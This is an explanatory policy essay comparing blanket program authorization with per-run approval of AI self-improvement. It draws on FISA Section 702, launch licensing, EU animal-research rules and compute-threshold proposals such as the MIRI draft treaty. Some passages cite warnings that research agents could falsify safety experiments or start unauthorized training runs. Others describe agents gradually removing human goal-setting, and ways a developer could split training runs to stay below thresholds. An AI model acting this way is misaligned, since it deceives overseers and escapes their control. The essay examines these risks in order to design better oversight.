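# Blanket program authorization versus step-by-step approval of AI self-improvement

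## What is being approved, and how approval rules differ

An approval requirement for AI self-improvement is a rule that a designated human reviewer must agree before some step in using AI to build better AI can go ahead. Scientists made a prominent early call for such a rule in March 2024, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together leading researchers from China and the West. The participants included three winners of the Turing Award in computer science, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to the organizers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The meeting's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five red lines for AI development, one of which rules out AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves "without explicit human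 approval and assistance".

The ban extends to an AI system that creates other systems "of similar or greater abilities", so a model that builds its successor counts as improving itself even if its own weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine how a model behaves) never change. The text does not specify who reviews the work, when they review it, or how much work one approval covers. The wording would allow either one approval at the start of a year of automated research or a separate approval for every model. The word "assistance" counts slightly against the yearly approval, since a program that ran all year without human help would have approval but no assistance, though a weekly meeting might be enough to count as help. The signatories also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain sizes or abilities. This request comes closest to defining what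 each approval would cover, but a developer who registers a run only informs the government and does not ask its permission.

Later texts also leave the unit of approval undefined. At the AI Seoul Summit, 27 governments and the European Union listed AI that acts "without explicit human approval or permission" among severe risks, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls for developers to demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing lines, which at least identifies a reviewer. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) observes that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear", and it recommends safeguards from a workshop of 20 experts without defining approval. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026),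 from civil society groups, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better models which in turn help to build the next. It asks for a common, independently verified threshold but names no unit of approval. This vagueness is acceptable in a scientists' statement of principle, but a statute or treaty has to be more specific because developers will want to know which jobs they may start.

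### From small experiments to release

Work on frontier models, the most capable of their time, starts with small experiments. A researcher changes one ingredient, such as the mix of training text, trains a small model and checks whether the change helped. Now an AI agent, a model that carries out many-step work on a computer by itself, often does this instead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the goal as merging the ideas that work into "a core training run". A training run is one continuous use of computing power to set or change a model's weights.

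The biggest training run is usually pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Engineers can test a checkpoint, return to it after a failure, or branch several different models from it. The developer then tests the model's abilities and safety, uses it internally for its own work, and perhaps releases it.

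Real development is messier than this sequence. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalog of more than sixty tasks in AI research, rejects sorting the tasks by stage of training, partly because training in practice can be far more complicated than pretraining plus post-training. This makes it harder to draft an approval rule, because a reviewer who approves runs must know where one run ends and the next begins, and a tree of checkpoints and branches has few obvious boundaries.

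Internal use is the step to watch in self-improvement. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI*, drawing on a workshop that included staff of frontier companies, that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them. One model can thus help build the next before either is released. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that recent high-profile incidents involved unreleased models, so rules that apply only at release would have missed them. As of April 2025, the US and British government testing institutes examined models only before external release (Clymer and colleagues, 2025).

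### Where AI systems already do the work

Epoch AI's catalog divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. AI systems have taken over much of the building. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. At OpenAI in mid-August 2026, agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organization. Their help with technical problems and monitoring runs had also grown notably since January.

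People still make most of the decisions. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents write, and people there still choose priorities and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. People also intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Still, the human share of the work can be very small. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance they could recover. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. People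 had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Companies have a commercial interest in reporting impressive numbers, and Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate productivity. But outside evidence also suggests that AI is speeding up the company's work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR, an evaluation organization, attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI help with coding.

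Self-improvement is therefore a matter of degree. Epoch AI rates AI's role in each research task from 0 to 5. At 0 AI adds nothing, at 1 it is marginally convenient, and at 2 it assists while a human drives. At 3 it collaborates, doing large chunks of the task under close direction. At 4 it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request, and at 5 it works autonomously from end to end. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work on this scale, and that over 90% was rated "collaborates" or higher. Level 4 is defined as including a human who "approves outputs", so a developer at that level already has human approval in the everyday sense that somebody clicked accept. If that satisfies the Beijing red line, the red line forbids very little.

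At the top of the scale, applied to the whole research process, agents design and train their own successors, which Anthropic calls closing the loop. OpenAI has set two targets on the way there. By its own measurements, it has reached the first, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The second, which it aims to reach by March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

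People use "recursive self-improvement" for very different stretches of this range. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called it a major factor in the lab's recent progress, meaning AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Usage varies even within Anthropic. The company's essay of June 2026 defines the term as a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, applies the term to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and writes that this is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. A ban on unapproved recursive self-improvement would have covered much of the recent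 work on Gemini under Kavukcuoglu's usage. At Anthropic, it would have covered nothing under the essay's definition and some of the company's current work under Amodei's. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) sorts methods by how far each closes the loop. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, also addresses how to distinguish routine development from recursive self-improvement. A sharper definition may not fully solve the problem. One AI researcher in a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the runaway improvement that people fear.

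### Four choices in any approval rule

In its essay on self-improvement, Anthropic says a credible pause in AI development would have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The company did not answer questions about how such a pause would work, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. An approval rule needs similar details. Its drafters have four choices to make, whether the reviewer is a company officer, a national agency or an international body.

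Approval rules differ in their unit, which is the amount of work that one decision covers. Program authorization, or blanket authorization, is one approval for a whole automated research program for a set period. Step-by-step approval requires a separate decision for each training run or each model generation. A generation is a model significantly more capable than the last one the developer put to use. The unit largely determines how many decisions the reviewer makes in a year and how much the reviewer can know about the work when making each one.

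The trigger determines whether a developer needs approval at all. Drafters could require approval always, only above a certain amount of computing power, or only past a capability threshold, which is a measured level of ability at which extra duties begin. They could also tie the requirement to the degree of automation. Clymer and colleagues suggest that AI agents automate most of a lab's research once the lab would lose more productivity by giving up the agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. They meant this marker as an aid to discussion and expressly not as a trigger. The trigger is easy to confuse with the unit of approval, but one rule can specify both. For example, it could require approval of each training run (the unit), but only after the developer's best model has passed some test of research skill (the trigger).

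Approval rules also differ in when the developer must stop and wait. If the developer must stop before training, the reviewer has a plan to read but no model to test. If the stop comes after training and before internal use, the reviewer can test the finished model, but somebody could already steal its weights. A stop before release comes too late for self-improvement, since the model may by then have spent months helping to build the next one. Some proposals would require the developer to wait but not to seek approval. Bodkin and colleagues mention a mandatory lag before a developer may use a model for AI research, alongside caps on research computing and the capability checkpoints that Amodei favors.

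The last choice, and the one drafters most easily forget, is what happens if the reviewer does not answer. If silence counts as consent once a deadline has passed, a developer gains by filing more requests than the reviewer can read. If silence counts as refusal, an understaffed agency can halt a company's research without finding anything wrong with it. Drafters can soften either default, for instance by letting the reviewer extend the deadline once or by sending unanswered requests to a higher body.

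### Three tests and an example company

Burden is the delay, staff time and disclosure of secrets that a rule imposes on developers and reviewers. Staff time is already scarce. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes most of the code. Disclosure may prove the heavier burden. According to Salvaggio, METR assessed Anthropic's acceleration at the company's request, but Anthropic still redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. A reviewer who must understand a training run before approving it will ask for the same kind of material.

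Gameability is how easily a developer, or an AI system, can keep to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. This can happen without bad faith. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power that went to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within the training work OpenAI analyzed. The chips were too valuable to leave idle, so researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. This broke no rule, because the restriction covered one class of model. An AI system under review may also do some of the paperwork, a possibility that older fields of regulation did not have to consider. Clymer and colleagues warn that agents with goals of their own could falsify safety experiments or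 start unauthorized training runs.

Protective value is how much a rule lowers the chance of serious harm, by stopping dangerous steps or by gaining time. Participants at the workshop Toner and colleagues describe feared that automation would leave people with less understanding of AI research and less time to react to its results. Approval helps with the loss of understanding only if the signer understands the file. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, who must explain it without help from AI, and that development of that piece stop if they fail. This standard may be too strict to apply to every file, but it is a good reason not to measure protection by counting approvals.

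A hypothetical company, described in round numbers, shows how much the number of approvals could vary with the unit being approved. In one year it runs one automated research program, 50,000 small experiments and 200 training runs that use enough computing power that it must report them to the authorities. It produces 6 models, each significantly more capable than the last. Each approval takes 30 days from filing to decision.

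| Unit of approval | Approvals in a year | Average time between filings | New filings during one 30-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research program | 1 | 1 year | 0 |
| Model generation | 6 | 61 days | 0 or 1 |
| Training run above the reporting size | 200 | 1.8 days | about 16 |
| Small experiment | 50,000 | 10.5 minutes | about 4,100 |

The figure for experiments is plausible, since Anthropic mentions a single faulty upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Six models a year is a fast pace. Anthropic's charts show Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 between November 2025 and June 2026, and a reviewer would have to decide whether each was "significantly" more capable than the one before. The 30 days are also an assumption, and their effect depends on the unit being approved. A month is about 8% of the year that a program authorization might cover and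 about half the average interval between two model generations. It is longer than a small experiment takes to run, and hundreds of times longer if the experiment takes an hour or two.

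## One authorization for a whole research program

Under a program authorization, the example company would file one request, wait 30 days, and then run its 50,000 experiments and train its six models without asking again. Governments already approve animal research, rocket launches and foreign surveillance in roughly this way, and an AI version would probably have similar rules. The surveillance program also has an unusually detailed public record, which shows how well such approvals work over time.

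### What the developer files and what the reviewer decides

The application has to describe the program's aims, its methods, the models that will do the work and the safeguards around them. The aims matter because making training 20% cheaper and building a successor that can run the lab are very different projects, even if the experiments look alike in the first month. The methods section would cover the kinds of experiments and training the company plans, the computing power it expects to use, and the actions agents may take without a person's agreement. The models need their own section, with test results, because they replace the staff whose qualifications an ordinary research application would list. The safeguards section would include who monitors the agents, who can stop a job, how the company protects its model weights, and which tests a new model must pass before the company adds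 it to the program.

The reviewer then decides whether to refuse the plan as a whole, approve it, or approve it with conditions. Approval would not establish that any particular model is safe, since most of the models do not exist yet. The reviewer would need a standard for judging whether the safeguards are good enough. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Legislators would therefore have to write the standard as well as the procedure.

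Once the program is running, the company reports accidents, new models and departures from the plan, and asks for an amendment before doing anything the authorization does not cover. At the end of the year it applies for renewal. The reviewer can also revoke the authorization early, but the rule for doing so is hard to draft. By July the company may have hundreds of agents in the middle of tasks and three new models, so the rule has to specify whether the agents must stop at once and whether the company may keep using models that the program produced.

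### Why approve the plan and not the runs

The simplest argument for program authorization is its low burden. An official who works 2,000 hours a year could spend all of them reviewing the example company's program as a whole, or 10 hours on each of its 200 large training runs, or less than two and a half minutes on each experiment.

A reviewer with the whole plan can also see how the experiments combine. One experiment might make agents better at choosing the next experiment, and another might let them start training jobs without a human signature. Each looks harmless on its own, but together they remove people from the process. A reviewer who handles runs one at a time, perhaps weeks apart, could easily miss this.

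Program review also directs attention to the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The paper's argument is about whom to regulate, but it also applies to approvals. A company's security, its monitoring of agents and its procedure for halting a job change little between run 1 and run 200, so it makes sense to examine them once, thoroughly. A program authorization also remains in force when work moves from one model to another, as it did after OpenAI restricted Astra.

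### Five generations from the file

The main weakness is that the reviewer decides when the least is known. Suppose the example company's application names its best current model, Model 0, to run the experiments. A new model is finished every 61 days and immediately takes over the research. Model 0 builds Model 1, Model 1 builds Model 2, and so on until Model 5, finished around the end of October, builds Model 6. The reviewer has test results only for Model 0. At a steady pace, Model 0 runs about 8,300 of the year's 50,000 experiments, and models that did not exist at approval run the other 41,700.

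The safeguards also become outdated. If the company promised to use Model 0 to monitor the agents, by November Model 0 would be checking the work of a model five generations newer, and it might miss a great deal. If the company upgrades the monitor along with the agents, Model 5 would be monitoring copies of itself, an arrangement that nobody reviewed. The company could make this change without an amendment if its application had specified "the best available monitor".

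An automated program can change its methods just as quietly. Suppose the application described agents that learn from tasks written by people. In March the agents find that tasks they write themselves work better, and in June they begin to grade the answers too. Each change is a sensible engineering decision, supported by an authorized experiment. By autumn people no longer set the training goals, although no one at the company decided that they should stop.

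*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when developers made progress mainly by scaling up pretraining, regulators could track the chips and energy going into a run. They could also predict roughly what the model would be able to do. Those predictions become less reliable as more of the improvement comes from other methods. They are hard to make for a year of automated research, since much of its purpose is to find improvements that nobody has thought of yet.

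Every research approval has this problem, because nobody knows the results of research beforehand. In AI self-improvement, unlike in most fields, the resulting systems then do further research. A biologist in the fourth year of a project is still the person named in the application, with the same lab and probably the same habits. In the example company, the AI system doing the research is what is most likely to change.

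### Animal experiments and rocket launches

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), on animals used in science, forbids any project without prior authorization and a favorable evaluation. One authorization can last up to five years, but it covers only procedures that the authority has evaluated and classified by severity, roughly how much they will make the animals suffer. The authorization also names the people responsible for compliance, which is worth copying where AI agents do most of the work. The authority has 40 working days from receiving a complete and correct application to decide, and can extend this once by up to 15 working days for complex projects. A 2019 amendment to the directive left these rules in place, and they still apply.

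Under European Union rules, a researcher needs an amendment for any change that may harm the animals' welfare, and the authority can withdraw an authorization if the work departs from it. The test for amendments would be difficult to apply to AI. A veterinarian can usually foresee that a second operation on the same mouse will add to its suffering, but a developer deciding whether to file for an amendment often cannot tell whether a new training method makes a model more dangerous until the model exists.

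The directive allows something close to a blanket authorization. Member states may approve several generic projects by one user together, but only if the projects serve regulatory requirements, or use animals for production or diagnosis with established methods. The broadest approval therefore goes to the most predictable work, whereas automated research on frontier models is very far from established methods.

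American launch licenses are more permissive. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), companies could get either a license for specified launches, which ended when those launches were done, or a five-year operator license, which covered one launch site, one family of vehicles and stated classes of payload. Newer rules, known as Part 450, have replaced both. The older licenses ended after March 10, 2026, according to the regulation as reproduced by CustomsMobile. Companies can now hold one license for multiple missions and vehicle types, according to AVweb's *FAA Streamlines Licensing For Commercial Space Launches*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which issues the licenses, expects the new rules to lower costs for operators and for itself without reducing safety. The older licenses ended too recently for a fair test of whether safety has been maintained.

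Under federal regulations (eCFR), a Part 450 license lasts at most five years, and the FAA may modify it at any time. It authorizes launches only "in accordance with the representations contained in the licensee's application", which the company must keep accurate for the whole term. According to the trade site New Space Economy, the company cannot change the vehicle's design, the trajectory or the safety procedures without FAA review. The FAA also watches each flight. Licensees must admit its observers and, under the same regulations, give it a console or another acceptable means of following every countdown.

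This separation of approval from observation is probably the most useful thing an AI rule could borrow. The reviewer would approve the program once and then receive a live record of every training job. Most of that record already exists, since a company needs it to run its own machines, but it would be harder to follow than a launch. A launch happens on a known day and a few specialists can follow it, whereas the example company starts experiments around the clock. The FAA's observers also know what a normal countdown looks like, and nobody has comparable experience of a research program run by a two-month-old model.

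### Surveillance by yearly certification

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American agencies collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), a special court approves the program rather than each target. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify to the court what surveillance they want and which procedures the agencies will follow. The court can approve these for up to a year, and the agencies then pick their own targets. For an ordinary FISA order, the government must show the court probable cause that the specific target is a foreign power or its agent.

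The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) counts 278 individual orders in 2025, covering an estimated 606 targets. Under Section 702, the agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets, and the court issued three orders. In one of the three, in February 2025, the court rejected a new certification on drug trafficking because two agencies' procedures did not spell out a stricter standard for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version seven weeks later. So a reviewer of whole programs can find a specific fault and get it corrected, at least when the fault is in the documents.

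In 2007 the United States used both program approval and individual approval for the same surveillance within a few months. In January the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court let the government judge for itself whether a communication involved a suspected associate of Al Qaeda. In May the court began requiring its own approval for every target. The Bush administration complained that individual orders took "considerable resources" and left an "intelligence gap", and in August Congress passed a temporary law that restored program approval. Section 702 followed in 2008. The complaint came from the party that wanted the change, so it is weak evidence of how much intelligence the agencies lost. The episode is better evidence of how quickly a burdensome approval rule can be overturned when a powerful applicant objects, since this one lasted about three months.

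Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), but collection continues because existing authorizations remain valid until their own end dates. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, says they end in March 2027. After that, without a new law, the agencies would generally need an individual order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to restore the program through the annual defense bill. The drafters of an AI rule would also have to decide whether a program that is already running may continue if the law behind it expires.

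### Broad drafting and scope drift

A developer can make a program authorization meaningless from the start by describing the program loosely. "Research into more capable and efficient AI systems, using current and future models" would cover anything the example company might do. A developer might do this without cynical intent, because a research team does not know in December what it will want to try the following September, and its lawyers will advise it to leave room. Section 702 certifications are similarly broad, with approved topics that include foreign governments and related entities. The estimated number of targets rose by 30% between 2023 and 2025, from 268,590, and the court did not have to approve any of the additions individually.

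The reviewer can discourage overly broad applications by authorizing only what the application has shown to be safe. A company that wants to use "future models" would then have to show that its safeguards would hold for models more capable than any it has. Few companies could show that today, so most would have to name specific models and apply again for any others.

Scope drift, the gradual departure of the work from what the reviewer approved, is harder to prevent. The problem is changes that nobody submits for approval. Other changes do go through the proper channel, and the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the federal privacy watchdog PCLOB, describes one. The National Security Agency (NSA) used Section 702 data to check foreign travelers for links to terrorism, and in 2024 it sought and received the court's approval to look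 for drug trafficking too.

In 2011, while the FISA court was considering a renewal, the government sent it a letter explaining that the NSA's equipment sometimes captured bundles of messages together, including messages between Americans. *The NSA Documents, Part II* (Wittes and Bateman, 2013) recounts the months of questions that followed. Judge John Bates found that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of protected communications a year that had no direct connection to a target, and that the court had approved earlier certifications without understanding this. He wrote that the collection was "fundamentally different from what the court has been led to believe" (quoted in IAPP's *NSA Gathered E-mails Prior to FISA Court-Ordered Revision*). He gave the government 30 days to correct the faults or stop that form of collection.

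Another case concerned what counts as a "query". From 2014 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had a filter in one of its systems that let analysts narrow a set of search results to one participant's messages. Congress and the court later added rules for every query of the data, but the FBI did not count using the filter as one. In February 2025 the Justice Department decided that it was. PCLOB staff report that nobody can now establish how often analysts used the filter. They think the harm to privacy was probably small, since it mostly displayed messages that the analyst had already retrieved. The Brennan Center is more concerned and says that other agencies use similar tools. When the court renewed the certifications in March 2026, it objected to filtering tools again. The Justice Department is appealing, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ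 to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026).

These cases also affect how much weight to give compliance figures. PCLOB staff found that at least 99.82% of the NSA's targeting followed the rules from 2021 to 2024, as did 98.5% of the FBI's searches for Americans in the months after Congress tightened the law in April 2024. Both rates are impressive, and I see no reason to doubt the counting.

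But the violations could not include a search that the FBI did not record as a search. A developer could likewise report near-perfect compliance for a year in which its agents did much of their work in ways the authorization's definitions did not cover.

### How much renewal and reporting can catch

Renewal gave the government an occasion to disclose the fault in 2011, and the threat of losing the program made the government correct it. Yearly renewal would come late for the example company. If the program departs from its plan in March, the reviewer may not learn of it until December, after the altered process has produced several more models. An agency can delete messages it should not have collected, but deleting a model's weights does not undo the model's influence on its successors. A shorter term would help, but with a two-month term the company would seek approval about once per model,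 which is effectively step-by-step approval.

Renewal files can also stay the same while the work changes. In its *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that several of the procedures before it were identical to ones it had already approved. Rereading them would not have exposed the FBI's filter, which Justice Department staff came across in August 2024 while reviewing an FBI field office. This is a good argument for giving reviewers of an AI program the right to visit, talk to engineers and look at the systems in use.

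Reporting duties have a similar gap, because agencies must report to the court only the violations they identify. Truthdig's *Judge Calls Out Feds for Repeated ‘Misrepresentation’ in Secret FISA Court* quotes an opinion in which Judge Bates recalled that an earlier approval, for telephone records, had rested on a "flawed depiction" of how the NSA used the data, despite oversight that the court had ordered. An AI rule could rely less on judgment by having the company's systems notify the reviewer automatically whenever a new model starts doing research, an agent gains a new permission or someone replaces a monitor. A stricter rule would suspend the authorization at that point until the reviewer agreed again.

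Congress eventually required approval for individual steps within the surveillance program. FBI staff now generally need a supervisor or lawyer to agree before they search the data for information about an American, and two audits follow each search. Such searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. PCLOB staff credit the reforms with better compliance, but they worry that the FBI now skips some searches it should make. They also heard of audit fatigue and of employees who feared punishment for a mistake. Engineers in an AI program that requires many internal approvals could similarly avoid a useful safety test because it needs a form.

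Refusing renewal also gets harder as people come to depend on a program. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing contained Section 702 information reported by the NSA. By December the example company's whole research operation would similarly depend on its authorization, and a reviewer who found a serious fault would be under pressure to order a repair and let the work continue. Judge Bates was angry in 2011 but still approved most of what the government had asked for.

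## Approval of each training run

Under a per-run rule, the example company would file for approval before each of its 200 large training runs, so the reviewer would not have to judge a whole year's models in advance.

Most proposals for such a rule set a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a run needs approval. A developer planning a larger run submits the training code and data, the number of chips, the expected length of the run and the tests it will do along the way. The reviewer approves the run, refuses it or asks for changes, and inspectors then check that the run on the chips matches what the developer submitted. Smaller runs are exempt, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists among the key advantages of a compute threshold because it spares low-risk work the burden.

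### Measuring a run in FLOP

Regulators measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and 10^25 FLOP is ten times 10^24.

A developer can estimate the total before the run starts. A standard language model does about two operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) to process each token, or fragment of text. Training takes about four more to work out how that parameter should change. This gives a simple formula:

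training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that Epoch AI gives.

An inspector can check the estimate against the hardware. An H100, a widely used AI chip, can do 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, 16,000 of them would take about 70 days to finish a run of Llama's size and about 18 days to finish a run of 10^25 FLOP. If a company filed for the smaller run and the chips were still running it after two months, the inspector would know that something in the filing was wrong.

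### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed procedure for approving individual training runs comes from a plan to stop frontier development altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a proposed treaty, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models.

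The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP and counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP and released the weights of many of them. The drafters reasoned that governments could not stop people from using those models but could stop large modifications.

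A training run needs approval if it uses between 10^22 FLOP and these ceilings, and needs none below 10^22. Sixteen H100s using faster 8-bit arithmetic would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. The draft therefore lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored and requires owners to put larger ones in declared facilities.

To get approval, a developer must provide all the training code, supervised access to all the data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. Training cannot start until at least one inspector from each of the two powers is physically present and has agreed in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes, which would give each government a veto over its rival's research. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Because engineers constantly adjust a run in progress, the draft has the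 coalition's technical body approve a set of small changes in advance.

That body can ask for checkpoints during the run, and can pause one run or a whole class of runs if it sees worrying abilities or behavior. It can also rerun declared workloads. For example, an inspector might repeat the training from one checkpoint with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Exceptions are possible for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, including some work above the 10^24 ceiling.

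Limits on training alone would not be enough, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing power. The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose systems, ways to train across scattered chips outside monitored facilities, methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", and improvements to AI chips. The coalition would class each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that governments monitor it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

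To enforce the research limits, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. This looked feasible in 2025, when Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff. It looks less feasible at a company where agents do most of the building, because interviewing an engineer may not reveal what several hundred agents tried last month. Scher and colleagues accept that governments must also control inference (running existing models) once AI can substantially automate AI development. They judged that models in August 2025 did not obviously have that ability. Agents now do enough research at OpenAI and Anthropic that I would treat that condition as already met.

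The MIRI draft would mostly prevent companies from improving their models. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was trained with 38 times as much computing power as the draft would allow. But a government that wanted to supervise frontier training could use the draft's procedure of filing, inspection, written approval and checkpoints with higher thresholds.

### Thresholds in law and in other proposals

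Existing laws with compute thresholds do not require developers to get official approval before starting a training run, however large. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents.

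*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, proposes requiring developers to hold a license to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. They would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including how to shut a system down. Data centers able to do more than 10^17 FLOP a second, roughly the capacity of 100 H100s, would need a separate license. A third license would cover applications built on licensed models, with automatic approval if the change adds no significant ability. It is unclear from the brief whether a training license would cover one run or several.

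| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 | Inspectors must approve the run |
| MIRI draft | 10^23 | Ban on post-training |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | Ban on all training, apart from exceptions |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties to test, report and secure |
| Proposed training license | 10^25 | License before training |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Duties to publish and report |

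The licenses are part of a larger plan, *A Narrow Path*, which aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. ControlAI's version also prohibits AI systems from improving other AI systems, whatever the size of the run. This rule addresses self-improvement more directly than any number in the table, but it is still difficult to decide what counts as improving another system. One commenter on *A Narrow Path* objected that such a ban would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. A strict version would prohibit much of the work at today's frontier companies, so the worry about popularity is at least realistic.

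Other plans combine approval with a ban, as MIRI's does. *Taking control* (2023) would allow only a single international institution to develop AI above one threshold. Above a lower threshold, developers would have to give a regulator affirmative evidence that the risks were acceptable. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), another proposal reserves training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and bans it above 2.5 × 10^25. Across these plans, the highest threshold for international control is more than a hundred times the lowest. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit abilities directly but cannot predict them before training.

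### One model, several runs

Suppose approval starts at 10^25 FLOP and the example company wants to train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. It could train to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, save a checkpoint, declare the run finished, and start a new run from that checkpoint. After four such runs it would have the same model without filing for approval. Engineers also stop and restart training for ordinary reasons, such as broken chips, so the pauses alone would be weak evidence of evasion.

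The MIRI draft has a version of this problem. Its articles on training define a run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, but they include no rule for adding up successive runs. Ten rounds of post-training, each just under 10^23 FLOP, total nearly 10^24. Inspectors would see each of these rounds and could refuse the next one. But they would not see rounds below 10^22 FLOP, and a hundred rounds just under that size also total nearly 10^24. The draft's ban on research into evading the thresholds might cover a new method of evasion, but stopping and restarting training would hardly count as research.

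Continued training raises the same problem even when the developer does not intend to evade the threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe a developer who starts with a model below a threshold and then improves it with a large amount of fine-tuning (further training on selected data). Fine-tuning usually took little computing power compared with pretraining, less than 10% in the three model families they plotted. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only pretraining, partly because remeasuring compute after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical.

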